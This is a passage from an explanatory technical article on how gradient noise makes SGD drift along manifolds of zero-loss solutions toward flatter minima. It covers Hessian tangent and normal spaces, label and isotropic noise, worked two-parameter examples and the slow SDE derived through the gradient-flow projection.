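# Noise-induced drift of gradient descent along a manifold of solutions

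## What are a solution manifold, its tangent space and its normal space?

Noise-induced drift is a slow, steady motion of a model's parameters along a set of equally good solutions, caused by randomness in the training procedure. It occurs in overparameterised models, such as many neural networks, which have more adjustable parameters than the training data can determine. Such a model can fit its training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, and *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026) points out that these solutions can perform very differently on new data. Because they all fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the model reaches. Describing how this happens requires some geometry for the set of solutions and some probability for the noise.

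### The set of exact fits

Take a model with D parameters, collected in a vector θ, and n training examples. Write fᵢ(θ) for the model's output on example i and yᵢ for its label, the output it ought to give. The training loss is the average error over the examples. With square loss it is

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ)².

The gradient ∇L is the vector of slopes of L, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore moves the opposite way, again and again:

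θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ).

The factor η is the learning rate, or step size.

The loss is zero only where all n equations fᵢ(θ) = yᵢ hold. These equations have D unknowns, so if D > n, we expect that θ can move in some directions without breaking the fit. If θ starts at an exact fit and moves by a small vector w, output i changes by ∇fᵢ · w to first order. Let J be the n × D matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇fᵢ. To first order, the outputs keep their values exactly when Jw = 0. If the rows of J are linearly independent (no row is a linear combination of the others), each row removes one direction of movement, leaving D − n directions.

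So far this describes only tiny moves, but the regular value theorem of differential geometry implies that if the rows of J are independent at every exact fit, the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension D − n. A smooth surface of any dimension is called a manifold. A solution manifold, written Γ, is a smooth, connected set of parameter settings that all minimise the training loss. The tangent space at a point of Γ consists of the directions w with Jw = 0, along which one can move without leaving Γ to first order. The normal space consists of all directions perpendicular to the tangent space.

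The rows are usually independent. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that for a network built from smooth functions, an arbitrarily small change to the labels is enough to make the set of exact fits either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension D − n. It also shows by construction that the set is not empty for a class of feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. If each example has b outputs instead of one, there are bn equations and the dimension is D − bn (Cooper, 2020, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*). A network with a million parameters and 20,000 examples of ten outputs each would have an 800,000-dimensional set of solutions.

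### Curvature separates the two spaces

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of L, and its eigenvectors are the directions that have those curvatures. Differentiating the square loss twice gives two terms:

H = (1/n) JᵀJ + (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ) ∇²fᵢ.

At an exact fit every error fᵢ − yᵢ is zero, so the second term is zero and H = JᵀJ/n. The factor 1/n does not change the eigenvectors, and if the loss is a sum over examples rather than an average, H = JᵀJ.

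The curvature along a unit vector w is then wᵀHw = ‖Jw‖²/n. This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Jw = 0, which defines the tangent space. So the eigenvectors of H with eigenvalue zero span the tangent space. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the n eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span the normal space. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) states this correspondence as a proposition. The Hessian is useful for this subject because computing it at a single solution is enough to find the directions in which the solution set extends from that point.

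Sharpness is a measure of curvature at a minimum, but authors define it differently. MacDonald and Vidal use the largest eigenvalue of H. Much of the work on noise uses the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

### A valley in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has two parameters, u and v, and one training example with target 1. The model is a two-layer network with one linear unit per layer and an input of 1, so its output is f = uv. The loss is L = ½(uv − 1)², and the solutions are the points on the hyperbola uv = 1. Its dimension is 2 − 1 = 1, the number of parameters minus the number of training examples. The hyperbola has two branches, and Γ can be the one where u and v are both positive.

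The output gradient is J = (v, u). On Γ, where uv = 1, the Hessian JᵀJ has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). Its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, u² + v². The normal direction is the output gradient, (v, u). The tangent direction is (u, −v), because a small step that scales u up and v down by the same proportion keeps their product at 1 to first order.

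| Point (u, v) | Rows of H | Trace of H | Tangent direction | Normal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, ½) | (¼, 1) and (1, 4) | 4.25 | (4, −1) | (1, 4) |

The points (1, 1) and (2, ½) both fit the data perfectly, but the valley is more than twice as steep at (2, ½). Moving 0.1 in the normal direction raises the loss to about 0.011 when starting at (1, 1) and about 0.022 when starting at (2, ½). Moving 0.1 in the tangent direction from (1, 1) raises it only to 0.0000125, because the hyperbola curves only slightly away from its tangent line over that distance.

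*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies the same loss and describes position on the valley by the imbalance Δ = u² − v². The positive eigenvalue, u² + v², then equals √(Δ² + 4), because (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v² and uv = 1. The valley is therefore flattest where u = v and gets steeper without limit as Δ moves away from zero in either direction. Caporali and colleagues use the same hyperbola and find the flattest solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

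The example is special in two ways. It has only one positive eigenvalue, so the trace equals the largest eigenvalue, which is not true in general. Also, every point on the hyperbola gives the same function, multiplication by 1, so the model's predictions don't depend on where training stops. In larger models, two points of Γ agree on the training examples but may disagree on all other inputs.

### Smoothness and constant rank

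The set of minimisers is not always a manifold. If the target in the example is 0 instead of 1, the solutions are the points with uv = 0, which form two straight lines that cross at the origin. Away from the origin, the tangent and normal spaces are defined as before. At the origin, the output gradient (v, u) is zero, the rank of J falls from 1 to 0, H is the zero matrix, and no single line can serve as the tangent space. Changing the target from 0 to any tiny positive number turns the two lines into a smooth hyperbola, which is a simple example of Cooper's theorem.

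A condition on the rank of J, its number of linearly independent rows, rules out such points. Rebjock and Boumal (2023) note in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* that if the rank has the same value r throughout a neighbourhood of the exact fits, the set of exact fits is a smooth manifold of dimension D − r. The rank can be less than n. For example, if one training example duplicates another, J has a repeated row and Γ has dimension D − n + 1.

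For losses other than square loss, the corresponding requirement is the Morse–Bott property, which says that the minimisers form a manifold and that H has eigenvalue zero in the manifold's tangent directions and no others. Rebjock and Boumal proved that, for any loss with two continuous derivatives, this property is equivalent near the minimisers to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which is often easier to check. The inequality requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least some fixed positive multiple of the excess loss. In the two-parameter model, with either target, the squared length of the gradient is 2(u² + v²) times the loss. Near the hyperbola uv = 1 that factor never falls much below 4, so the inequality holds, but near the crossing at the origin it shrinks to zero and the inequality fails. The equivalence needs the second derivative, because Rebjock and Boumal give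 a function with only one continuous derivative that satisfies the inequality although its minimisers form a cross.

The theory of the drift requires slightly stronger assumptions. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, assume that the loss is three times continuously differentiable, that Γ is a twice continuously differentiable manifold, and that H has rank D minus the dimension of Γ at every point of Γ. They also assume that gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to a point of Γ from anywhere in some neighbourhood of Γ. Whether large networks meet these conditions is partly an empirical question, though Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that the global minimisers of highly overparameterised models typically form connected manifolds.

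### Three kinds of gradient noise

Computing ∇L exactly takes a pass through all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a cheaper random estimate that is correct on average. The gradient noise ξ is the difference between the estimate and the full gradient, and the update becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η (∇L(θₖ) + ξₖ).

The noise ξ has mean zero. Its covariance Σ is a D × D matrix, the average of ξξᵀ, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the noise along a unit direction w. Σ can depend on the parameters, and its values on Γ matter most.

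Minibatch noise comes from estimating the gradient on a few randomly drawn examples. Its covariance is inversely proportional to the number of examples drawn, and Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) stress in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* that it vanishes wherever the training loss is exactly zero. No example can have a negative loss, so if the average is zero, every example's loss is at its minimum and has zero gradient, and every minibatch gives the same gradient. The approximation theorists have often used for this covariance, a multiple of H, therefore fails at an exact fit, where the covariance is zero but H is not.

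Label noise is fresh random error added to the labels at every step. Li and colleagues take the case in which each step uses one random example and shifts its label up or down by δ with equal probability. At an exact fit the error fᵢ − yᵢ is zero, so the shift alone remains, and the noise is ±δ∇fᵢ. Averaging over examples gives

Σ = (δ²/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ = δ² JᵀJ/n = δ²H,

where the Σ with a subscript is a sum and the one on the left is the covariance. In the valley uv = 1 this noise lies entirely along the normal direction (v, u), with variance δ²(u² + v²). It has no tangential part at all, there or on any other Γ of exact fits.

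Unlike minibatch noise, label noise persists after the model has fitted the data. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that minibatch noise falls with the square of the remaining error, while label noise does not decay. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which only multiply several matrices together. It reports that random motion along each component of the target stops once the network has learned that component, unless the labels are noisy.

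Isotropic noise has equal variance in every direction, Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. It rarely arises naturally in training, but an experimenter can add it to the gradient. Of the three kinds of noise, only this one acts along the tangent space at an exact fit.

### Fluctuation across the valley and the two time scales

Near Γ the loss is approximately quadratic in the normal directions. Follow one of them, with curvature h > 0, and let z be the displacement from Γ along it. The gradient is hz, so SGD gives

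zₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) zₖ − η ξₖ.

Each step shrinks the displacement by a constant factor and adds a new random kick. For small η this is close to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion pulled back to its centre by a linear force. It spreads out until the pull and the kicks balance. If each kick has variance σ², the variance V of z must then satisfy V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ², and solving for V gives

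V = ησ² / [h(2 − ηh)] ≈ ησ²/(2h) for small ηh.

In *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derived the exact formula for the steady-state variance in any number of dimensions. Earlier work had used an approximation for small steps. The exact variance is 2/(2 − ηh) times the approximate one, so it is about 1% larger when η = 0.01 and h = 2, and twice as large when ηh = 1. At ηh = 2 there is no steady state.

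The shape of the fluctuations depends on the kind of noise. Isotropic noise produces a variance V ≈ ησ²/(2h) in a normal direction with curvature h, so the fluctuations are smaller in steep directions than in gentle ones. Label noise is stronger in steep directions, with σ² = δ²h, so the curvature cancels and V ≈ ηδ²/2 in every normal direction. In both cases the typical distance from Γ is of order √η.

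In a tangent direction, h is zero, so nothing pulls the parameters back. Isotropic noise then produces a random walk whose variance after k steps is about η²σ²k. This variance keeps growing and becomes comparable to 1 only after about 1/(η²σ²) steps.

The parameters therefore move on two time scales. Without noise, the displacement across the valley shrinks like e^(−ηhk), so the parameters get close to Γ, and the fluctuations settle, in about 1/η steps. Moving a distance along Γ that doesn't vanish as η becomes small takes about 1/η² steps. This is true of the random walk just described. Li and colleagues show that it is also true of a steady drift of size η² per step, which arises from the fluctuations across the valley even when the noise has no tangential part. At η = 0.001, the first scale is about a thousand steps and the second about a million.

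These figures leave out the curvature. The approach to Γ takes about 1/(ηh) steps, where h is the smallest positive eigenvalue of H, so the two scales would be about equal if h were as small as η. The constant-rank condition keeps the positive eigenvalues away from zero on any closed and bounded piece of Γ, so the two scales are separate there once the learning rate is small enough.

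## How can noise with zero mean push training steadily along a valley?

Noise can push training steadily along a valley because it keeps the parameters off the valley floor, where the gradient is zero. At their typical distance from the floor, which is of order √η, the gradient has a small component along the valley. This component points the same way on both sides of the floor, so its effect accumulates, while the random kicks themselves average to zero and produce at most a random walk. Two parameters are enough to show where this component comes from and to calculate its size.

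### A straight valley of changing width

Take the loss

L(x, y) = ½ λ(x) y²,

with λ(x) > 0 everywhere. Its minima are the line y = 0, so x is the tangent direction and y the normal direction. The function λ(x) is the curvature across the valley at position x: the valley is narrow where λ is large and wide where λ is small. On the line, λ is the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it is also the trace.

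The slope of the loss is ½λ′(x)y² along x and λ(x)y along y. If the gradient noise ξ acts only on y, with mean zero and variance s², the two updates are

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η/2) λ′(xₖ) yₖ²

yₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ(xₖ)) yₖ − η ξₖ.

The force on y changes sign with y and averages to zero. The force on x, −½λ′y², depends on y only through y², so it is the same at y = 0.1 and y = −0.1. At a fixed distance from the line, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so every excursion from the floor, to either side, moves x towards the wider part.

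To find the speed, replace y² by its average. With x held fixed, y settles to the steady variance derived earlier,

V = ηs² / [λ(2 − ηλ)].

Putting V into the update of x gives an average change per step of

−(η/2) λ′V = −η²s²λ′ / [2λ(2 − ηλ)] ≈ −η²s²λ′/(4λ) for small ηλ.

To calculate the effective drift, we assume that y is already in equilibrium, substitute that equilibrium into the update of x, and take the expectation. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) calls this method quasistatic.

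The result depends on how s² varies along the valley. For label noise, a suitable model is f = √λ(x) · y with target 0, which has exactly this loss. On the line its output gradient is (0, √λ), so label noise of size δ has s² = δ²λ. The λ in the denominator cancels and the drift is

−(η²δ²/4) λ′(x),

which is gradient descent on the curvature itself, with a very small step. (Off the line, this label noise also has a component along x, proportional to y. It has mean zero and does not change the drift at this order.)

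For isotropic noise, s² = σ² at every x, and the drift is

−(η²σ²/4) λ′/λ = −(η²σ²/4) (ln λ)′.

This also lowers λ, but the effect is weaker where the valley is steep, because the fluctuations are smaller there. The two kinds of noise push training toward the same points when there is only one normal direction, but they can push it toward different points when there are several.

### The size of the effect

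Let λ = 1 + x², η = 0.01 and δ = 1. Then λ′ = 2x, and label noise changes x by −0.00005x per step on average. Over 10,000 steps, this multiplies x by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If x starts at 1, the curvature λ falls from 2 to about 1.37 in that time. Halving x takes about 13,900 steps.

The motion across the valley is much easier to see than the drift along it. The typical size of y is √(ηδ²/2), about 0.07, and at x = 1 each step moves y by about 0.014, nearly 300 times the average movement of x. The noise-free training loss fluctuates around ½λV, which declines from about 0.0050 to 0.0034 over the run.

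With isotropic noise and σ = 1, the drift alone would move x from 1 to about 0.75 in the same 10,000 steps. But isotropic noise also moves x directly, and the resulting random walk has a standard deviation of 1 by then, so you could not see the drift in a single run.

### Why the average of y² is enough

Replacing y² by V is justified because y fluctuates much faster than x drifts. The effect of a kick on y lasts about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is between 50 and 100 steps in the example. In 100 steps the drift changes x by only half a percent, so λ(x) is practically constant while y runs through its whole range of values.

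The drift is steady because fluctuations in y² average out over time. A run of 10,000 steps contains 100 to 200 stretches of this length, and the values of y² in different stretches are nearly independent. If the noise acts on y alone and its accumulated effect is roughly Gaussian, ln x falls by 0.5 on average over the run, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. So about two thirds of runs from x = 1 should end between 0.57 and 0.64. In a run whose length is a fixed multiple of 1/η² steps, the number of independent stretches grows like 1/η. The relative scatter therefore shrinks like √η, and in the limit of small steps x follows a deterministic path.

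The same separation supports arguments in higher dimensions. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) studies linear networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. It assumes a uniform bound on the Hessian in the normal space and argues from this that fluctuations away from the solution manifold relax rapidly. It then argues that the parameters are unlikely to leave the neighbourhood of the manifold during the period of interest, which is of order B/η² steps for minibatches of B examples.

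### Drift against a slope

The floor of a real valley may slope slightly, so it is useful to know how steep a slope the drift can overcome. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) adds a weak term, ½ελ₀x², to the same two-parameter loss and uses λ(x) = λ₀ + λ₁x² + λ₂x⁴, with λ₀ = 8, λ₁ = −2 and λ₂ = 1. The floor is then lowest at x = 0, but the valley is widest at x = ±1.

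The noise in this model comes from shifting the whole loss surface by small random amounts, which gives s² = 2σλ², where σ here measures the strength of the shifts. The steady variance is then about ησλ. Near x = 0, the slope pulls x inwards with force ελ₀x, and the fluctuations push it outwards with average force −λ₁λ₀ησx. The outward force is larger when ησ exceeds −ε/λ₁, which is ε/2 for these values.

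Yang and colleagues derived this threshold by a longer route, writing the equation for the probability density of x and y and integrating out the fast variable y. The threshold agreed with their simulations. Below it, training ended at the sharper global minimum, and above it, at flatter points with slightly higher loss. Much stronger noise made training diverge. For ε = 0.001 the threshold is ησ = 0.0005, so weak noise can overcome a slope this slight.

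### Second order in two senses

The drift does not appear in a first-order analysis. Near a point (x₀, 0), the linear approximation to the gradient is (0, λ(x₀)y), so in that approximation y is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and x never moves. The force on x comes from the next term of the expansion, which is quadratic in y, so doubling the displacement quadruples the force. This is the first sense in which the drift is a second-order effect.

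The second sense concerns the learning rate, since the drift per step is proportional to η². One factor of η multiplies the gradient in every update. The other comes from the average of y², which is itself proportional to η. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, point out these separate origins and test the combined prediction on a loss with four parameters,

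|θ₃ + θ₄| θ₁² + |θ₃ + 2θ₄| θ₂².

Here the curvatures change at a constant rate along the valley, so only the learning rate should affect the speed of the drift. At each learning rate, training ran for 1,000 steps to let the fluctuations settle, and the change in the trace of the Hessian was measured over the next 1,000. This change was proportional to η². If the fluctuations came from a different source and their typical size did not scale as √η, the force would still be quadratic in the displacement, but the drift could scale as a different power of η.

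The hyperbola uv = 1 shows the same thing with no expansion. Let e be the error on the noisy label, uv − 1 plus or minus δ. One step of SGD replaces u by u − ηev and v by v − ηeu. In the imbalance Δ = u² − v², the terms proportional to e cancel exactly, leaving

Δₖ₊₁ = (1 − η²eₖ²) Δₖ.

An error of either sign shrinks the imbalance Δ. Close to the valley, the average of e² is about δ², so Δ decays at a rate of about η²δ² per step. With η = 0.01 and δ = 1, a run that starts at (2, ½) sees Δ fall from 3.75 to about 1.4 after 10,000 steps, while the trace of the Hessian falls from 4.25 to about 2.4. For finite steps near the balanced point u = v, Hofmann gives a rate of η²δ²/(1 − η) in this notation. The extra factor of 1/(1 − η) arises because fluctuations of uv around 1 add to e².

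### The discovery in neural networks

Two groups found this effect without relying on a two-parameter model, in papers that appeared about six months apart in 2019. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that networks trained with label noise reliably ended up as simple functions, whatever their initial parameters, while networks trained without it stopped near the first exact fit they reached. In one experiment, they fitted a two-layer network to points in the plane. Without label noise, the length of the fitted curve settled at about 5.2. With label noise, the network first reached nearly zero training error, and then the curve shortened to about 4.3 over a much longer period.

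To explain the drift, Blanc and colleagues expanded the SGD update to third order around an exact fit. The first terms give an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with equal variance in every normal direction. Averaging a later term over that process gives η² times the gradient of a simple quantity, the squared length of the output gradient ∇fᵢ, averaged over the training examples. At an exact fit, this quantity equals the trace of the Hessian, up to a constant that depends on whether the loss includes the factor ½. They note that Guozhong An's 1996 analysis of label noise was not detailed enough to reveal the effect.

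Their theorem applies to any network with smooth activation functions. Suppose training with label noise starts very near an exact fit where the averaged quantity has a nonzero slope along the solution manifold. Then, with high probability, after η^(−1.6) steps the parameters have moved at least a constant times η^0.4, and the quantity has fallen by an amount of the same order. If the slope is zero, the parameters stay within the smaller distance η^0.44 throughout that period. The exponents fit the simple calculation, since η^(−1.6) steps at a speed of η² cover a distance of η^0.4.

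This is strong evidence for the direction of the drift, but it gives little information about where training ends up, because the distance η^0.4 goes to zero with the learning rate. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, add that in large models the theorem requires the movement to be too small to affect the predictions. They extended the result by repeating the local analysis around a sequence of reference points. Li and colleagues then followed the motion for the full 1/η² steps, using a limit theorem that also covers other kinds of noise.

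Wei and Schwab reached the drift by a route closer to the calculation above. They assumed that the loss near the minima is ½Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ², where the curvatures λᵢ depend on the position along the valley, and that the fluctuations across it had already reached a steady state. They also assumed that the covariance of minibatch noise is proportional to the Hessian. With minibatches of B examples drawn from n, they found that the trace of the Hessian changes on average by

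−(η²/4B) (1 − B/n) ‖∇ tr H‖²

per step, where the gradient is taken along the valley. The change is never positive, and it is zero for full-batch training, where B = n.

The assumption about minibatch noise is the weaker part of the argument, because it fails when the model fits the training data exactly. Their image classifiers did not reach an exact fit. The training loss kept fluctuating and its minimum was about 0.005, so some noise remained. To follow the drift, they took points along the training path and ran noiseless gradient descent from each one to project it onto the valley floor. The estimated trace decreased on average along the projected path, which agrees with the prediction but does not test the rate given by the formula.

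### From one curvature to the third derivative

The calculation carries over to any number of dimensions. Let θ* be a point on Γ and z a small displacement in the normal space. Expanding the gradient gives

∇L(θ* + z) ≈ Hz + ½ ∇³L[z, z],

where ∇³L holds the third derivatives of the loss, and the square brackets mean that two of its three slots are filled with z. The first term has no tangential part and averages to zero. The average of the second depends on z only through the covariance C, the average of zzᵀ. Along a unit tangent direction v, the drift per step is therefore

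−(η/2) tr(C ∂ᵥH),

where ∂ᵥH is the rate at which the Hessian changes as the parameters move along v. In the two-parameter valley, C has the single entry V and ∂ᵥH the single entry λ′, and the expression reduces to −(η/2)λ′V. In higher dimensions ∂ᵥH also includes any turning of the Hessian's eigenvectors, which Wei and Schwab neglected.

The noise determines C. By the exact result of Liu and colleagues, a steady covariance in a quadratic valley satisfies

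HC + CH − ηHCH = ηΣ,

and their derivation requires only that the noise have a finite steady covariance, which need not be Gaussian. For small steps the third term on the left is negligible. With label noise, Σ = δ²H, and the solution in the normal space is ηδ²/2 times the identity. The drift is then −η²δ²/4 times the slope of tr H along v. Damian and colleagues reach the same coefficient. They insert the finite-step covariance into ½∇³L and obtain the gradient of a regulariser, a quantity that training lowers in addition to the loss, which tends to ¼ tr H as η goes to zero.

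The informal explanation in Li and colleagues gives η²/2 instead of η²/4 because it takes the normal fluctuations to have variance η when δ = 1. The process written there actually has variance η/2, which is the usual ηδ²/2 with δ = 1. This variance gives η²/4, in agreement with the paper's formal corollary for label noise. The corollary for isotropic noise also has a factor of ½, but the theorem behind it gives ¼, as does the two-parameter calculation.

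Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive a version that does not assume a steady state. They treat the mean and the covariance of the parameters as two quantities that evolve together, and neglect departures from a Gaussian distribution. The mean then descends the effective loss

L + ½ tr(CH).

The added term is the average extra loss that the fluctuations cause. The gradient in this rule applies only to H, with C held fixed, so the drift does not always lower the average loss. Holding C fixed makes no difference for label noise in the valley ½λ(x)y², where V is about ηδ²/2 at every x. For isotropic noise, V is about ησ²/(2λ), so the average loss ½λV is ησ²/4 everywhere along the valley. Holding V fixed while differentiating gives the correct force, −(ησ²/4)(ln λ)′, which moves the parameters towards wider parts of the valley even though the average loss there is no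 lower. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, use the term semi-gradient for the direction that SGD follows on the manifold.

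## How is the drift calculated for any loss and any noise?

The averaging calculation applies to one point of Γ at a time and assumes that the fluctuations across the valley have already settled there. But over 1/η² steps, the parameters θ move a finite distance, the normal directions turn, and any noise along Γ adds a random motion. To account for all of this in one calculation, Li and colleagues track Φ(θ) instead of θ. Φ(θ) is the point on Γ where training would end if it continued from θ without noise and with infinitely small steps. It always lies on Γ and moves slowly, and its equation of motion depends only on the noise covariance and the derivatives of the loss on Γ.

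### Speeding up time

The first step is to measure time in units of 1/η² steps, so that step k happens at time τ = η²k. In a short interval dτ, SGD takes dτ/η² steps. Each step moves the parameters by −η∇L, which adds up to −(1/η)∇L dτ. The random kicks have covariance η²Σ each and are independent, so their covariances add up to Σ dτ. For small η, SGD therefore behaves like the stochastic differential equation

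dθ = −(1/η) ∇L(θ) dτ + Σ(θ)^½ dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Its increments over an interval dτ are independent, with mean zero and variance dτ in every direction. The matrix Σ^½ is the symmetric square root of Σ.

On this time scale the noise has a fixed size, while the gradient's pull toward Γ grows without limit as η goes to zero. The parameters therefore stay closer to Γ as η shrinks, and the remaining problem is to find how they move along it.

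### Where the noise-free path ends

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The gradient-flow projection Φ(θ) is the point that this flow approaches from θ as t goes to infinity. The flow does not move points on Γ, so Φ(θ) = θ there.

In the straight valley L = ½λ(x)y², the flow obeys dx/dt = −½λ′y² and dy/dt = −λy. Dividing one equation by the other gives dx/dy = λ′y/(2λ). If y is small, x hardly changes during the descent, so we can hold λ and λ′ fixed and integrate from the starting height down to zero. The result is

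Φ(x, y) ≈ (x − λ′y²/(4λ), 0).

With λ = 1 + x², the flows from (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both reach Γ at x ≈ 0.9375. The point of Γ nearest to both starting points is at x = 1.

When the solutions form the hyperbola uv = 1, gradient flow never changes the imbalance Δ = u² − v², because u² and v² change at equal rates. So Φ(u, v) is the point of the hyperbola with the same imbalance as (u, v). From (2, 1) the flow ends at about (1.817, 0.550), where the trace of the Hessian is 3.61. The point of the hyperbola nearest to (2, 1) is about (1.867, 0.536), where the trace is 3.77.

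Φ and the nearest point on Γ agree to first order in the distance from Γ but differ at second order, which is the order of the drift. Wei and Schwab in effect evaluated Φ numerically when they ran noiseless gradient descent from points along a training path.

### Itô's rule and the term that vanishes

Itô's rule, the chain rule for random paths, gives the change in Φ(θ) as θ moves at random. When a path moves by a small amount dθ, a smooth function g of one variable changes by g′dθ + ½g″(dθ)², plus smaller terms. On a smooth path, dθ is proportional to dτ, so the squared term is negligible. Brownian motion moves by about √dτ in a time dτ, so its square is of order dτ, the same order as the change from an ordinary velocity. Over many short intervals, the fluctuations in the squares average out, leaving a steady motion. For example, if W is standard Brownian motion, W² grows by dτ on average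 in each interval, although W is as likely to fall as to rise.

Applied to Φ, Itô's rule gives

dΦ(θ) = −(1/η) ∂Φ ∇L dτ + ∂Φ Σ^½ dW + ½ ∂²Φ[Σ] dτ.

The matrix ∂Φ contains the first derivatives of Φ, and ∂²Φ[Σ] is the sum of Σᵢⱼ ∂²Φ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ over all pairs of parameters i and j.

The first term has a factor of 1/η, which would make it diverge as η goes to zero, but the term vanishes because ∂Φ∇L is zero everywhere near Γ. Gradient flow takes all points on one path to the same endpoint, so Φ is constant along the path and its derivative in the direction −∇L is zero. Li and colleagues choose Φ for this property.

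The nearest point on the floor does not have this property. In the straight valley, the nearest point to (x, y) is (x, 0), which has no second derivative in y, so Itô's rule adds no correction. The whole drift remains in the first term, as −(1/η)·½λ′y². This term does not diverge, because y² is of order η, but we would still have to average it over the fluctuations of y. We don't need to average with Φ, because it already includes the full return to the floor after each kick.

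Since θ stays within a distance of about √η of Γ, we can replace it by Y = Φ(θ) in the two remaining terms. The learning rate then disappears from the equation:

dY = ∂Φ(Y) Σ(Y)^½ dW + ½ ∂²Φ(Y)[Σ(Y)] dτ.

The non-random part is ½∂²Φ[Σ] per unit of slow time, or (η²/2) ∂²Φ[Σ] per step of SGD.

### The derivatives of Φ

We can't write Φ as a formula for a neural network, so the equation is useful only if we can compute Φ's derivatives on Γ from those of the loss. At any point of Γ, the first derivative ∂Φ is the orthogonal projection P onto the tangent space. Φ maps each point of Γ to itself, so ∂Φ leaves every tangent vector unchanged.

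If w is a normal vector, the gradient at the nearby point Y + tH†w is tw to first order in t, because the pseudo-inverse H† divides by the curvature in each normal direction and gives zero in the tangent directions. Since ∂Φ∇L = 0 at this point, dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives ∂Φw = 0. Noise in a normal direction therefore has no first-order effect on Y and can affect it only through the second derivative of Φ.

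Li and colleagues obtain the second derivative by differentiating identities such as ∂Φ∇L = 0. We can reach the part that produces the drift more directly by following one kick back to the floor. Suppose a kick displaces the parameters from Γ by a small normal vector z. Under gradient flow the displacement decays as e^(−Ht)z. As long as it lasts, the second-order part of the gradient moves the parameters along Γ with velocity −½P∇³L[z(t), z(t)]. Adding up this velocity over the whole return gives a total displacement of −½P∇³L[X], with

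X = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Ht) zzᵀ e^(−Ht) dt.

A matrix in the square brackets means that ∇³L is summed against its entries, just as ∂²Φ is summed against Σ.

For random kicks, we replace zzᵀ by its average, which is the normal part of the noise covariance, Σ⊥. Differentiating the integrand and integrating it again shows that X then solves

HX + XH = Σ⊥.

The left-hand side, as a function of X, is the Lyapunov operator ℒ_H, so X = ℒ_H⁻¹(Σ⊥). In the basis of eigenvectors of H, this is Xᵢⱼ = (Σ⊥)ᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the curvatures in normal directions i and j. The curvatures are all positive, so the denominator is never zero within the normal space.

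For small steps, the steady covariance C of the fluctuations satisfies the same equation with ηΣ on the right-hand side, so C = ηX and the two calculations agree. Direct averaging adds up the remaining effects of all past kicks at one moment, while Φ accounts for the total effect of a single kick over all later times.

### The slow SDE

To write the result for any noise, split Σ into three parts:

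- the tangent part, Σ∥ = PΣP
- the normal part, Σ⊥ = (I − P)Σ(I − P)
- the mixed part, Σ⊥∥ = (I − P)ΣP, which measures the correlation between normal and tangent kicks.

The slow SDE of Li and colleagues is then

dY = Σ∥^½ dW − ½ H†∇³L[Σ∥] dτ − P∇³L[H†Σ⊥∥] dτ − ½ P∇³L[ℒ_H⁻¹(Σ⊥)] dτ,

with every quantity on the right taken at Y. Training starts the process at Φ(θ₀), where θ₀ is the initial parameter vector.

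The random term, Σ∥^½ dW, is the noise along Γ. The method leaves it unchanged because no force opposes it. Under label noise this term is zero, so the slow SDE is deterministic.

The term with Σ∥ in the brackets compensates for the bending of Γ. Suppose Γ is a circle of radius 1, as it is for the loss ⅛(u² + v² − 1)². A random step of length s along the tangent line ends at a distance √(1 + s²) ≈ 1 + s²/2 from the centre, slightly outside the circle. If the tangent noise has variance 1, s² averages dτ in each interval, and the term moves Y inwards by ½dτ to keep it on the circle. This correction is normal to Γ and doesn't push Y towards any particular part of it. Li and colleagues prove that the term is the same for all losses with the same Γ.

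The gradient is zero all along Γ, so differentiating it twice along a curve in Γ with velocity v and acceleration a gives ∇³L[v, v] + Ha = 0. So H†∇³L[v, v] equals minus the normal part of a, which depends only on how Γ bends.

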